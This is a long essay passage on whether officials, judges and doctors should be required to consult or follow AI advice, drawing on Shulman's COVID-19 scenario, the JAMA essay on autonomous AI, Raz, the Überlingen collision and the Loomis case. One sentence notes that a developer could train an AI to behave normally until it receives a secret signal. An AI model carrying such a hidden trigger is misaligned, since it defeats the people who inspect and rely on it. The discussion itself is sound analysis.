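Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with how someone inquires, without their consent, for the good of their own beliefs. Trial judges do something like this when they keep hearsay from jurors who might want to hear it, because jurors are assumed to give it too much weight. In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Ahlstrom-Vij defends the practice by arguing that we cannot rely on ourselves to improve our own thinking. The research on algorithm aversion supports that claim, because overconfident people are the least likely to ask for a correction.

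In the chapter *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that it isn't enough to rebut the view that such interference is always wrong. A defender must also say when it is right. Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions:

- **Burden of proof.** The available evidence must make it highly likely that the interference improves some people's beliefs and makes nobody's worse.
- **Alignment.** Other reasons, such as moral or practical ones, must either favour the interference too or be silent about it.

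A requirement to consult AI can easily fail the burden-of-proof condition. Suppose ten caseworkers each decide 100 cases. Under the rule, nine of them each get 8 more cases right, while the tenth, who was already better than the AI, takes some bad advice and gets 3 more wrong. The office gains 69 correct decisions, but the rule has left one person worse informed. The Medicare programme for advanced scans arguably failed the alignment condition, because the paperwork put patients at risk of harm regardless of how the software affected doctors' judgment.

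Defenders can reply that most of these rules aren't paternalistic. Pritchard (2013) uses seat-belt laws as an example of ordinary paternalism, but has to stipulate that they exist only to protect the wearer, because someone without a belt can also injure other passengers. Similarly, requiring a judge to read a risk assessment is meant to benefit defendants and the public, and any improvement in the judge's beliefs is a means to that end. Judges also accept rules about how they reach decisions when they take the job. On this view the tenth caseworker's loss is acceptable, because what matters is how many families the office treats correctly.

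This reply is convincing for officials and professionals, but less so for voters, who hold no office and have not agreed to let anyone direct their reading, though their votes do affect other people. It may also support a stricter requirement than defenders of consultation want. If the interests of those affected justify making a judge look at the advice, they might also justify making the judge follow it whenever doing so would produce fewer errors.

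Another difficulty is that the rule-maker may not know enough to interfere. *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* argues that a paternalist needs unusually good knowledge, which most are unlikely to have. A legislature that orders courts to consult a tool needs to know that the tool is accurate for the defendants in those courts, and that judges decide better with it than without it. A developer's test results can show only part of this. The objection supports trying a tool in some courts before imposing it on all of them, and it is stronger for new AI systems than for formulas with decades of recorded outcomes.

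### Leaders, blame and AI advice

Shulman set out the argument about governments in a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Shulman was describing AI systems that forecast the effects of policies far better than people do and are honest enough for rival parties to trust. The argument is that officials often know roughly what they should do but avoid it because they would be blamed if it went wrong. If AI advice were public, officials who followed it could point to it afterwards, and those who ignored it would have no excuse if things went badly.

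A small calculation shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a minister can pay for a vaccine in advance, with a 30 percent chance that it fails. The minister gains 1 unit of political credit if the vaccine succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, but loses only 0.5 by waiting, because voters rarely notice a slow decision. Paying is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, which is worse than −0.5, so the minister waits. Now suppose a trusted AI has publicly recommended paying. The minister loses only 2 if the vaccine fails, because paying followed the best available estimate, and also loses 2 by waiting, because everyone knows the minister ignored the advice. Paying is now worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so the minister pays.

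The calculation does not depend on the AI being right. The same incentives would push the minister towards a bad purchase if the AI wrongly recommended one, so the argument holds only if the advice is both trusted and accurate.

### The COVID-19 scenario

Shulman illustrates the argument by asking what AI advisers would have changed at each stage of the COVID-19 pandemic. Before the outbreak, experts already knew that a severe pandemic was likely at some point and that coronaviruses were a leading candidate. Shulman puts the eventual damage at over $10 trillion and argues that the odds of a pandemic in any given year were high enough to justify spending tens of billions of dollars or more annually on prevention. With that money, governments could have built surveillance networks that identified the new virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

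Local officials in Wuhan may have had reasons to play down the outbreak, since causing a panic could have hurt their careers. In the scenario, AI advisers tell them what would best serve the country, and following that advice protects them from blame. National leaders have their own AI, which pieces together what is happening from mixed local reports and warns them how much an uncontrolled outbreak would damage the party's reputation. While containment is still possible, AI advisers tell governments which flights to stop, whether their contact tracing is adequate and how to fix it if it isn't.

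In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed its own COVID-19 test, which was faulty, and meanwhile prevented others from testing. Shulman imagines an AI that tells the president how the resulting spread would affect the next election, which would give the president a reason to overrule the agency.

The argument about blame matters most for vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production in advance, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks spending ten times as much or more would have been worthwhile. Shulman estimates that European governments lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved by haggling over prices. Politicians feared being embarrassed if they bought a vaccine that didn't work, and nobody would have blamed them as clearly for buying too little. If everyone could see the AI's recommendation, Shulman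 says, "you look much worse to the voters when you go against the advice". The AI would also have identified obstacles to challenge trials, which deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results sooner. One such obstacle is a committee that delays a decision by three days because it goes home for the weekend.

After the vaccines arrive, the same advisers help governments weigh the benefits of closing schools against the lost learning. They also tell people things that their political side might not want to hear. Shulman suggests, for example, that an AI built by conservatives would have told conservatives that opposition to vaccines was killing their own voters.

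Better surveillance mainly needs money and the will to spend it, and finding a slow committee needs detailed knowledge of how an agency works. Of these steps, only the ones involving local officials and vaccine purchases depend directly on who takes the blame, so those are the ones a requirement to consult AI could plausibly improve.

### Wiblin's objections

Wiblin suggests that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman answers that some people already forecast such matters better than others, so forecasting them must be a skill that can be improved. For example, people who understood the science in detail were more likely to believe that vaccines could arrive quickly, while others relied too heavily on how slow past trials had been. This reply is persuasive for questions where some people have shown that they forecast well, but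 less so for choices unlike any that a government has faced before.

Wiblin also doubts that people would trust the AI even if its record were excellent, since they trust bad sources now. Shulman answers that leaders needn't persuade everyone. They can use an AI that their own allies have built or checked, and they have a strong interest in policies that work. This explains how AI could help a president privately, but not how it would shift blame, because advice that voters distrust gives a president no protection, and voters won't punish anyone for ignoring that advice. Shulman later gives a more relevant answer, that even if only 5 percent of voters took such advice seriously and switched parties because of it, politicians would have to pay attention.

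Wiblin objects that an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replies that much of the public would find this horrible, and that the tactic works only when voters blame the wrong people for the delay. Voters with good AI could tell more accurately who was responsible, for example by separating the damage done by a hurricane from that done by a poor government response. But this assumes that voters will ask the AI, and Shulman acknowledges elsewhere in the interview that people often prefer news that flatters their side.

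The scenario therefore depends on people of different parties trusting the same answers. Shulman proposes that each party train or inspect its own AI, rewarding it only for accurate predictions, and examine its internal workings to learn what it treats as true. If left-wing and right-wing computer scientists did this separately and got the same answer, even a voter who didn't understand the details would have a reason to believe it. Shulman concedes that checking another party's AI is very difficult today, because a developer could train it to behave normally until it received a secret signal. Doubts about who controls the AI would be even more serious if the law required people to use it.

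### What a legal duty would add or spoil

Shulman does not propose such a law. The interview describes an expectation that would grow as an AI built up a record of good forecasts, until ignoring it looked reckless. The closest it comes to a requirement is the suggestion that politicians might demand proof that an AI is trustworthy before the government deploys it, which would put the burden on the AI's developer rather than on officials. Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, also wants governments to adopt AI forecasting and fact-checking tools faster, and points out that useful technologies often arrive years after they become possible. But Qureshi proposes building better tools, teaching institutions to use them and recruiting perhaps a few hundred more people to the work, without requiring anyone to use the tools.

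A law could still add something, because a leader who is free to choose can consult the AI privately and publish the answer only when it is convenient. If ministers had to obtain and publish a forecast before certain decisions, voters would also see the inconvenient ones. Anyone could then compare the forecasts with what happened, which would help build the record that Shulman's argument depends on. The requirement could start before the public trusted the AI, and it would apply even to leaders who would rather not see a forecast.

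The United States already has a similar rule that doesn't involve AI. The Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency, must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of Congress approves, but members remain free to vote for an expensive bill. Whether ignoring the estimate hurts them politically depends on the agency's reputation, which Congress can't create by passing a law.

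A badly written duty to consult AI could damage the trust it depends on. Shulman's reason for believing the AI is that rivals have tested their own systems and reached the same answer. A statute that named one approved system would let the governing party choose everyone's adviser, and the opposition would have good reason to distrust its advice. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring forecasts from two systems, one chosen by the opposition. If the two disagreed, voters would at least learn that the answer was uncertain.

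The law could also protect officials for longer than the AI's accuracy justified. Protection based on the AI's reputation fades when its forecasts start to fail, but officials can point to a statute until the legislature repeals it, which may take a long time. The 2014 law on Medicare scans still requires doctors to consult approved software, although the agency no longer approves any.

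## The case for requiring people to follow AI advice

Some writers object that people who are required to consult AI can still reject good advice. Their argument assumes that the AI is more accurate than the person and that the person can't tell when it is wrong. If both are true, letting people override the AI makes decisions worse on average. In the earlier example of 100 cases, someone who accepted right and wrong advice at the same rate did best by accepting all of it, while someone good at telling right advice from wrong could be more accurate than the AI.

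### Doctors against AI

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the health company executive Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They argue that on "cognitive" tasks such as diagnosis, AI working alone is likely to give better care than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI, and that it will probably be ready for some of this work by 2030.

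Their proposal goes further than requiring doctors to follow AI advice, because it would take the doctor out of the decision. But the same reasoning supports the requirement too. If patients suffer because doctors overrule better advice, a rule against overruling it would help even if a doctor still signed every order.

The authors reviewed research published since January 2024. They concluded that AI already matches or beats doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) report these comparisons from the essay:

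| Task | AI | Doctors | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations | 90% (Google's AMIE) | 37% | Actors played the patients |
| Putting the right diagnosis first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases (OpenAI's o3) | 15.9% of 302 cases | The doctors saw only some of the cases |
| Diagnosing 56 difficult cases within an $8,000 budget | About four times as many correct, at 19.1% lower cost per case (Microsoft's system) | The baseline | The doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet |
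| Finding the best insulin dose for type 2 diabetes | Median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Measures speed on one narrow task |

Only the insulin trial tested the AI on patients under treatment. Still, the gaps are large, and they support the first premise.

The second premise rests on experiments in which people paired with a more accurate AI did worse than the AI alone, which proponents blame on algorithm aversion and deskilling. Clinicians can also fail to notice bad advice. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a study of 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased AI. That result also counts against requiring people to follow the AI, because such a rule would have made the clinicians accept every biased prediction.

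Ezekiel Emanuel said in an interview (Southwick, 2026) that the better AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake. If the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, the figure Emanuel used, it makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 cases. A doctor who corrects all 10 but rejects 1 percent of the sound advice adds about 100 new errors. To break even, the doctor could reject sound advice only about once in a thousand cases.

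But an AI that is right 60 percent of the time, as o3 was on complex cases, makes 4,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases. A doctor who rejects 1 percent of its correct advice adds 60 errors, but needs to correct only 60 of the AI's 4,000 to make up for them. Doctors would probably reject more than 1 percent, so they would have to correct more. Even so, Emanuel's argument is strongest when the AI is almost always right, and much of the essay's evidence comes from hard cases where it is often wrong.

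Two of the authors, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, have money or careers at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI, which made o3, and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. In a later opinion piece, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla called for experiments that put AI in control and disclosed that he had invested in a start-up where doctors supervise AI assistants.

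These interests are a reason to check which studies the authors left out. According to epocrates, they dismissed a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, since the field moves fast. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and o3 too, which probably strengthens the first premise. But this isn't evidence of how well doctors can spot the errors that newer models still make.

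### How doctors replied

In a response to the essay, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician objects that doing better on measurable steps, such as following a guideline, doesn't always make patients healthier. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI support tool improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Because the trial tested clinicians using AI, it can't show how AI alone would have done, but its results suggest that record-keeping can improve without making patients healthier. Much of the essay's evidence doesn't measure patients' health.

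The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors, so it has an interest in the outcome. In June 2026 it adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). In August it published a framework of doctors' lasting responsibilities, including clinical judgment and accountability. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, "is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" Whyte also objected that some of the studies the essay cited were simulations and that some contradicted its conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

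The complaint about simulations is fair, and Emanuel and coauthors concede it. The question about the practice of medicine is less damaging, because even if doctors can do many things that AI can't, they might still be better off accepting its diagnoses.

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman distinguish diagnosis from treatment in a commentary summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They acknowledge that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine. An AI might correctly calculate that surgery gives an 85-year-old the best chance of living five more years, while the patient would rather avoid months of recovery. A hospital persuaded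 by this argument could require doctors to follow AI on diagnosis but leave treatment decisions to doctors and their patients.

Robert Wachter, a physician and author, agrees that AI often does better when someone gives it a well-chosen set of facts. His dispute with Emanuel and Baker-Butler is about who gathers those facts. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when lay people described the case than when it received a written summary. In a reply published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that these people were passing on someone else's symptoms, and that one of them turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache".

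Supporters of requiring people to follow AI advice prefer a study of 461 real visits, which is better evidence than a simulation. An AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patients and made worse recommendations, even though they had access to the AI's. But the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, so requiring them to do so might have closed part of the gap.

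### Selective defection

The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout made a more general case for obedience two decades before the JAMA essay. *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* argues against what they call "selective defection", which means following a reliable rule except when a case seems special. They argue that if a formula is more reliable than an expert, it is more likely to be right when the two disagree. Experts usually accept that the formula will be more accurate in the long run but deny that it is right about the case in front of them.

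Bishop and Trout blame overconfidence, which persists because people rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out. A manager who hires good staff after interviewing them never sees how the other applicants would have done, so he or she credits the interview for the good hires. But predictions made after unstructured interviews are less accurate than predictions based on the written file alone.

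A story from intensive care shows how hard such beliefs are to test. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant, recalls patients whose scans and scores showed no change. Each time, Ackerson says, acting on a feeling that something was wrong changed the outcome. That may well be true, but to judge how reliable the feeling was, we would also need to know how often Ackerson had it and nothing happened, and people seldom remember those occasions.

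In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (2002), Bishop and Trout cite experiments in which experts who could override a formula predicted less accurately than the formula alone. They conclude that overriding is a good idea "only in very unusual circumstances". They make an exception for experts with a well-tested theory of why the formula works. For example, doctors understand why most factors matter in a formula for predicting the spread of prostate cancer, so they may know when one is misleading. Even then, Bishop and Trout expect that someone could build the expert's knowledge into a better formula.

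They would also trust a proven formula in places where nobody has tested it. Their example is a score for predicting violent reoffending, developed on Canadian psychiatric patients and then confirmed on other groups. If they had to assess violent criminals in India, they would still prefer the score to unaided judgment, because nobody has tested that judgment there either. This is sensible for someone who must decide today, but it doesn't justify a legislature in ordering judges to obey an untested score, because a legislature has time to test it first.

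### The broken leg

The standard objection to always following a formula comes from Paul Meehl. In his example, a formula that is usually right predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula.

Whether letting people make such exceptions improves decisions depends on how rare broken legs are and how well people recognise them. Suppose the formula makes 1,010 predictions, each about a different man. It is right in 90 percent of 1,000 ordinary cases. The other 10 men have broken legs, and it is wrong about all of them. A person who can override the formula corrects 9 of those 10 predictions, but also mistakes 50 of the ordinary cases for exceptions and overrides those too. The formula was right about 45 of the 50 and wrong about 5, so these overrides lose a net 40 correct predictions. The total number of correct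 predictions falls from 900 to 869.

To come out ahead, this person could override at most 11 of the 1,000 ordinary cases. If broken legs were ten times as common, the same person would gain 90 correct decisions and lose 40. The right to override would also be worth having if missing a broken leg did five times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, because the 9 corrections would then count as much as 45 ordinary ones.

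When every error in a yes-or-no prediction matters equally, overriding a formula helps only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the cases people choose to override. Here it would have been wrong in only 14 of 59. If a formula predicts that a group of men will go to see a film, overriding it for those in plaster casts easily passes this test, but overriding it for those who merely don't seem in the mood probably doesn't.

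A rule to follow AI could therefore allow exceptions only for facts that the AI lacked and that a second person can check. No list of such facts could be complete, because, as Meehl and two colleagues pointed out, the range of events that could upset a prediction is infinite. A broader exception for "unusual circumstances" would cover more of them, but it would also let people override the AI on any hunch.

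Meehl's formula couldn't account for the man's leg, but a language model that reads his medical notes could. Exceptions should therefore become rarer. Those that remain will often depend on things nobody wrote down, such as a patient's tone of voice, which are the hardest for a second person to check.

### Raz on authority

Even if AI advice is accurate, requiring people to follow it needs a further justification. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, as Darwall (2011) summarises it in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, is that an authority is normally justified if treating its directives as binding helps people act better on the reasons they already have. A judge, for instance, already has good reason not to jail people who pose no danger. If a risk tool identifies those people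 better than the judge can, obeying it helps the judge act on that reason.

On this view, a binding directive replaces a person's own assessment rather than being weighed alongside it. This fits with the worry that people will selectively ignore the advice. A judge who weighs the tool's advice against a hunch will depart from the advice whenever the hunch is strong, and overconfident people have strong hunches.

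Raz's test is harder for AI to pass than it first appears. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives reasons to act. A risk score has at most theoretical authority. It may give a judge reason to believe that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of reoffending, but it doesn't establish whether 30 percent is high enough for prison. A legislature that makes the score binding must choose the cut-off itself, and the tool's accuracy doesn't justify that choice.

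People must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani examines in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A judge who can't find out how often a tool is wrong in local cases can't tell whether obeying it helps.

Darwall objects that doing better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority over you. You might grow richer by obeying a neighbour who is very good with money, but that doesn't give the neighbour a right to give you orders. The objection is weaker for judges and employees, because their duty to follow the AI would come from a statute or an employer that already has some right to direct their work. It is stronger for groups that govern themselves. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test fails to capture what makes democratic authority legitimate. Even if an AI wrote better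 laws than a parliament, it would lack the legitimacy that comes from being elected.

*Against Deference to Authority* accepts Raz's aim but rejects his conclusion. It argues that an automatic habit of obeying, which people can set aside when they need to, would probably lead to better results than excluding their own reasons altogether. Such a habit would handle exceptions like the broken leg well, but Bishop and Trout would doubt that people can keep to it, since the experts in the experiments they cite saw more exceptions than there were.

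### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airline pilots already have to follow instructions from a machine. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether they are getting dangerously close. It first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate, so one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

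On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying more than 40 schoolchildren and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The lone Swiss air traffic controller on duty told the Tupolev to descend. As it descended, its collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the crew to climb. Learmount reported in FlightGlobal that the crew kept descending, that the controller repeated his order seven seconds later, and that the crew ignored a second TCAS instruction to climb faster. The Boeing's TCAS had instructed its crew to descend, and they reacted within about two seconds, according to the accident archive BAAA. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

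The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) didn't settle which instruction the Tupolev's crew should have obeyed, though American rules already put TCAS first (Albright 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). The TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the German investigators' finding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. In November 2003 ICAO ruled that a TCAS resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

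If both crews had obeyed the controller, that might also have saved both aircraft, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. TCAS was the better choice for a common rule because it gives both crews instructions at once, even when the controller is busy or mistaken.

This is a good precedent for requiring obedience, but few other decisions resemble it. The pilots had only seconds to act and couldn't check which instruction was right, whereas a judge or doctor can usually ask for more evidence. Coordination also matters much less elsewhere. Defying TCAS can make it dangerous for the other crew to obey, but a doctor can reject an AI's diagnosis of one patient without making its diagnosis of the next patient wrong. Everyone on both aircraft wanted to avoid a collision, while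 a defendant, a victim and a judge may each want a different sentence even if they agree about the risk.

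## The case against compulsion

Supporters of compulsion mostly judge a decision by whether it is correct, but opponents raise four objections that would hold even if the AI were more accurate than the person. First, people can't properly answer for a decision that a rule forced on them. Second, the person affected may have a claim to a human judgement, and the professional may have a claim to exercise their own. Third, advice often contains a choice about what matters as well as a prediction. Fourth, whoever controls a compulsory adviser gains influence over every decision it informs. Only the fourth objection has much force against a requirement only to consult the AI. The others mainly count against a requirement to follow its advice, though they can also apply to consultation when people stop thinking for themselves.

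### Answering for a decision

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) takes accountability to mean giving an account of how and why the state acted. On this view, whoever signs a decision should have done the thinking that its reasons describe. If a benefits officer signs a ruling only because a rule requires adopting the AI's answer, the reasons in it are not the officer's own.

Some courts already enforce a duty of this kind. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider written submissions about a proposed development on land that First Nations women held sacred, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind" to the issues. Staff could help him learn what the documents contained, but he could not simply accept their assessment of the arguments. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary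 is considering "someone else's view". British and Australian courts may also overturn a decision if an official relied on a tool so heavily that they never exercised their own discretion, though American law has no equivalent doctrine.

Burchett allowed officials to have help, so an official may read an AI forecast along with the file, but one who must adopt the forecast exercises no discretion. A legislature could avoid this legal problem by passing a statute that binds the minister to a score, because the minister would then have no discretion to exercise. The doctrine therefore mainly restrains agencies and managers who impose obedience on their own authority, and the objection to a parliament imposing it is political.

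Even a requirement to consult an AI can breach this duty if the AI writes the reasons. Nevada's employment department expects its drafting system to cut the time for an unemployment ruling from three hours to five minutes. Nobody can read the transcript of an hour-long hearing in five minutes, so a referee who works at that speed will know the case mainly through the draft. Mistakes of fact may then be permanent because, as experts quoted in press coverage warned, a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

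Pasquale also argues that AI can't replace a human law clerk, because it merely predicts the next word and has never experienced hardship. This is the weaker part of the case, since a system that predicts words can still produce sound legal reasoning. The argument also doesn't depend on it, because the minister in *Tickner* failed in his duty even though he relied on human staff, who could understand hardship.

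Defenders of compulsion can reply that officials have long signed work they didn't do. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who defends some rubber-stamping as a way for overworked officials to reach good decisions with a tolerable amount of effort. Judges also rely on pathologists' findings without being able to repeat the autopsies. An official can honestly say they followed a tool because it has been right more often than they have, and that may be a better reason than a hunch.

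Telling a claimant that the tool is usually right gives her the same reason as everyone else, and nothing she can answer. If she hears instead that her dates were inconsistent, she can explain them. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Pasquale accepts that a driver filmed passing a red light needs no full explanation of the ticket, so a rule that officials must follow the tool would do little harm there.

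### Loomis and the risk score

A Wisconsin case shows how hard it is to let judges use a score without letting it determine the sentence. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It rated him high on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the company's secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account.

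The state supreme court upheld the sentence in July 2016 but limited how judges may use the tool. According to the ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report that contains a score must include a warning to the judge about the tool's limits, including that its formula is secret and that no study had yet tested it on Wisconsin offenders.

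A rule that made judges follow the score would plainly conflict with this ruling, but one that only made them consult it would not. The court noted that several states already required judges to receive risk assessments.

But the ruling gives the score an odd role. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and the supreme court counted this in the sentence's favour. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider the score but may not rely on it. Taken strictly, that rule would make the tool useless. In the earlier example of 100 cases, a judge whose answers the advice never changes has *r* and *w* both at zero, and scores 70 with or without it. If the score does tip a close case, it decided that case, whatever other reasons the judge lists. Law professor Christopher Slobogin made a similar point in ProPublica's *State High Court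 Rules On Crime Predictor*, saying that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely.

The duty to give independent reasons is more useful, because it corrects a fault in Virginia's system, where judges can avoid writing an explanation by agreeing with the worksheet. A Wisconsin judge who uses the score must write reasons that would support the decision without it, so agreeing is no easier than disagreeing. Justice Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would be difficult, since members of the supreme court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

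Some people object that compulsory advice threatens judicial independence. The threat is greater when someone with power over a judge's career can apply pressure in a particular case, as when Chinese judges must explain deviations to their court's leaders, than when a general law limits every judge. Independent judges must already apply the maximum and minimum sentences that legislatures set. A published statute that tied sentences to a score would be strange and perhaps unjust, but it would apply openly to every judge.

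### Claims to a human judgement

European law gives some support to the idea that people are entitled to have a human decide about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. A requirement to consult AI seems to satisfy Article 22 easily, because a person still decides.

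The EU's top court, the CJEU, made that less certain in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA only supplied the score, and a bank decided whether to lend. But the German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU held that the score itself counts as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

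By the same reasoning, Article 22 would apply to a rule that a bank's staff must follow the score. It might also apply to a requirement to consult the score, depending on how often staff reject the advice. A person is probably deciding if staff reject it in a third of cases, but if they reject it once in a thousand, the employer may struggle to show this, even if the written policy leaves staff free to disagree. Politicians have considered weakening the right, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a proposal to do so disappeared from a draft compromise between member states during negotiations over a wider package of changes to EU digital law.

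It is harder to say why anyone should have this right. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tests four possible grounds:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population;
- the person affected has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons;
- a machine might fail to reason properly or to treat people as individuals;
- machine decisions might harm society more widely.

Huq finds that none of the arguments he examines justifies a general right to a human decision. A machine can be more accurate than people. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Human decisions replaced the tool, and the city then found bad pipes at a far lower rate.

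Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, among the people it rates as 30 percent likely to reoffend, about 30 percent do. Calibration alone would be too weak a protection, because a tool that gave every defendant the average risk would be well calibrated but wouldn't help a judge distinguish between them. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq's aim more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

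Better decisions on average may not satisfy someone who wants a person to listen. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who focus on human error leave out. A father facing eviction may want to speak to somebody who could be moved by what he says, even if that person makes more mistakes than a formula. He still has that chance if the person deciding his case only has to consult the AI's advice, but the hearing becomes a formality if they have to follow it.

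People can also correct errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Huq retells Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. Her case supports leaving a person free to reject the output, though it doesn't show how often such people catch errors or introduce new ones.

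If the right belongs to the person affected, perhaps they could choose whether the official sees the AI's advice. A defendant who expects a low risk score has good reason to want the judge to see it. But this choice would be hard to protect. Suppose half of all defendants have a 10 percent risk of reoffending, the other half have a 50 percent risk, and they all know which group they are in. If everyone in the low-risk group asks for a score, a judge can infer that anyone who doesn't ask has a 50 percent risk.

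Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has failed to serve any of the purposes people have offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. The article proposes involving people before, after and "above" the automated process, as well as within it. One way to do this would be an appeal to someone who hasn't seen the AI's advice. This would suit compulsory consultation, because the first official would benefit from the advice and the claimant would still get an independent judgement.

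#### What professionals can claim

Professionals also complain that a rule takes away the judgement they trained for. Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to insist on human medical judgements, and a California judge who warned that technology can't replace the "depth of judicial knowledge, experience, and expertise". The American Medical Association's campaign to keep AI under physician oversight rests on a similar claim.

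The groups that oppose compulsion are defending their own status as well as their patients and defendants. Doctors have discretion because it is supposed to help patients, so a doctor who uses it badly has little reason to complain if a hospital limits it. If a nurse is required to read an AI's warning about sepsis, reading it takes a minute and she still decides what to do.

The complaint is much stronger when the nurse must act on advice that she thinks is harmful. If an AI recommends sending a patient home and the nurse can see that he is getting worse, requiring her to follow the advice would make her take part in something she believes is wrong. A hospital could let her refuse and call a second clinician, but that would in effect give her a right to override the AI. Even institutions that favour scoring have seen the need for overrides. The Wisconsin ruling quotes guidance from the state's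 corrections department, which predicted that staff would disagree with a risk assessment in about 10 percent of cases and encouraged them to override it when they did.

### Who chooses the ends

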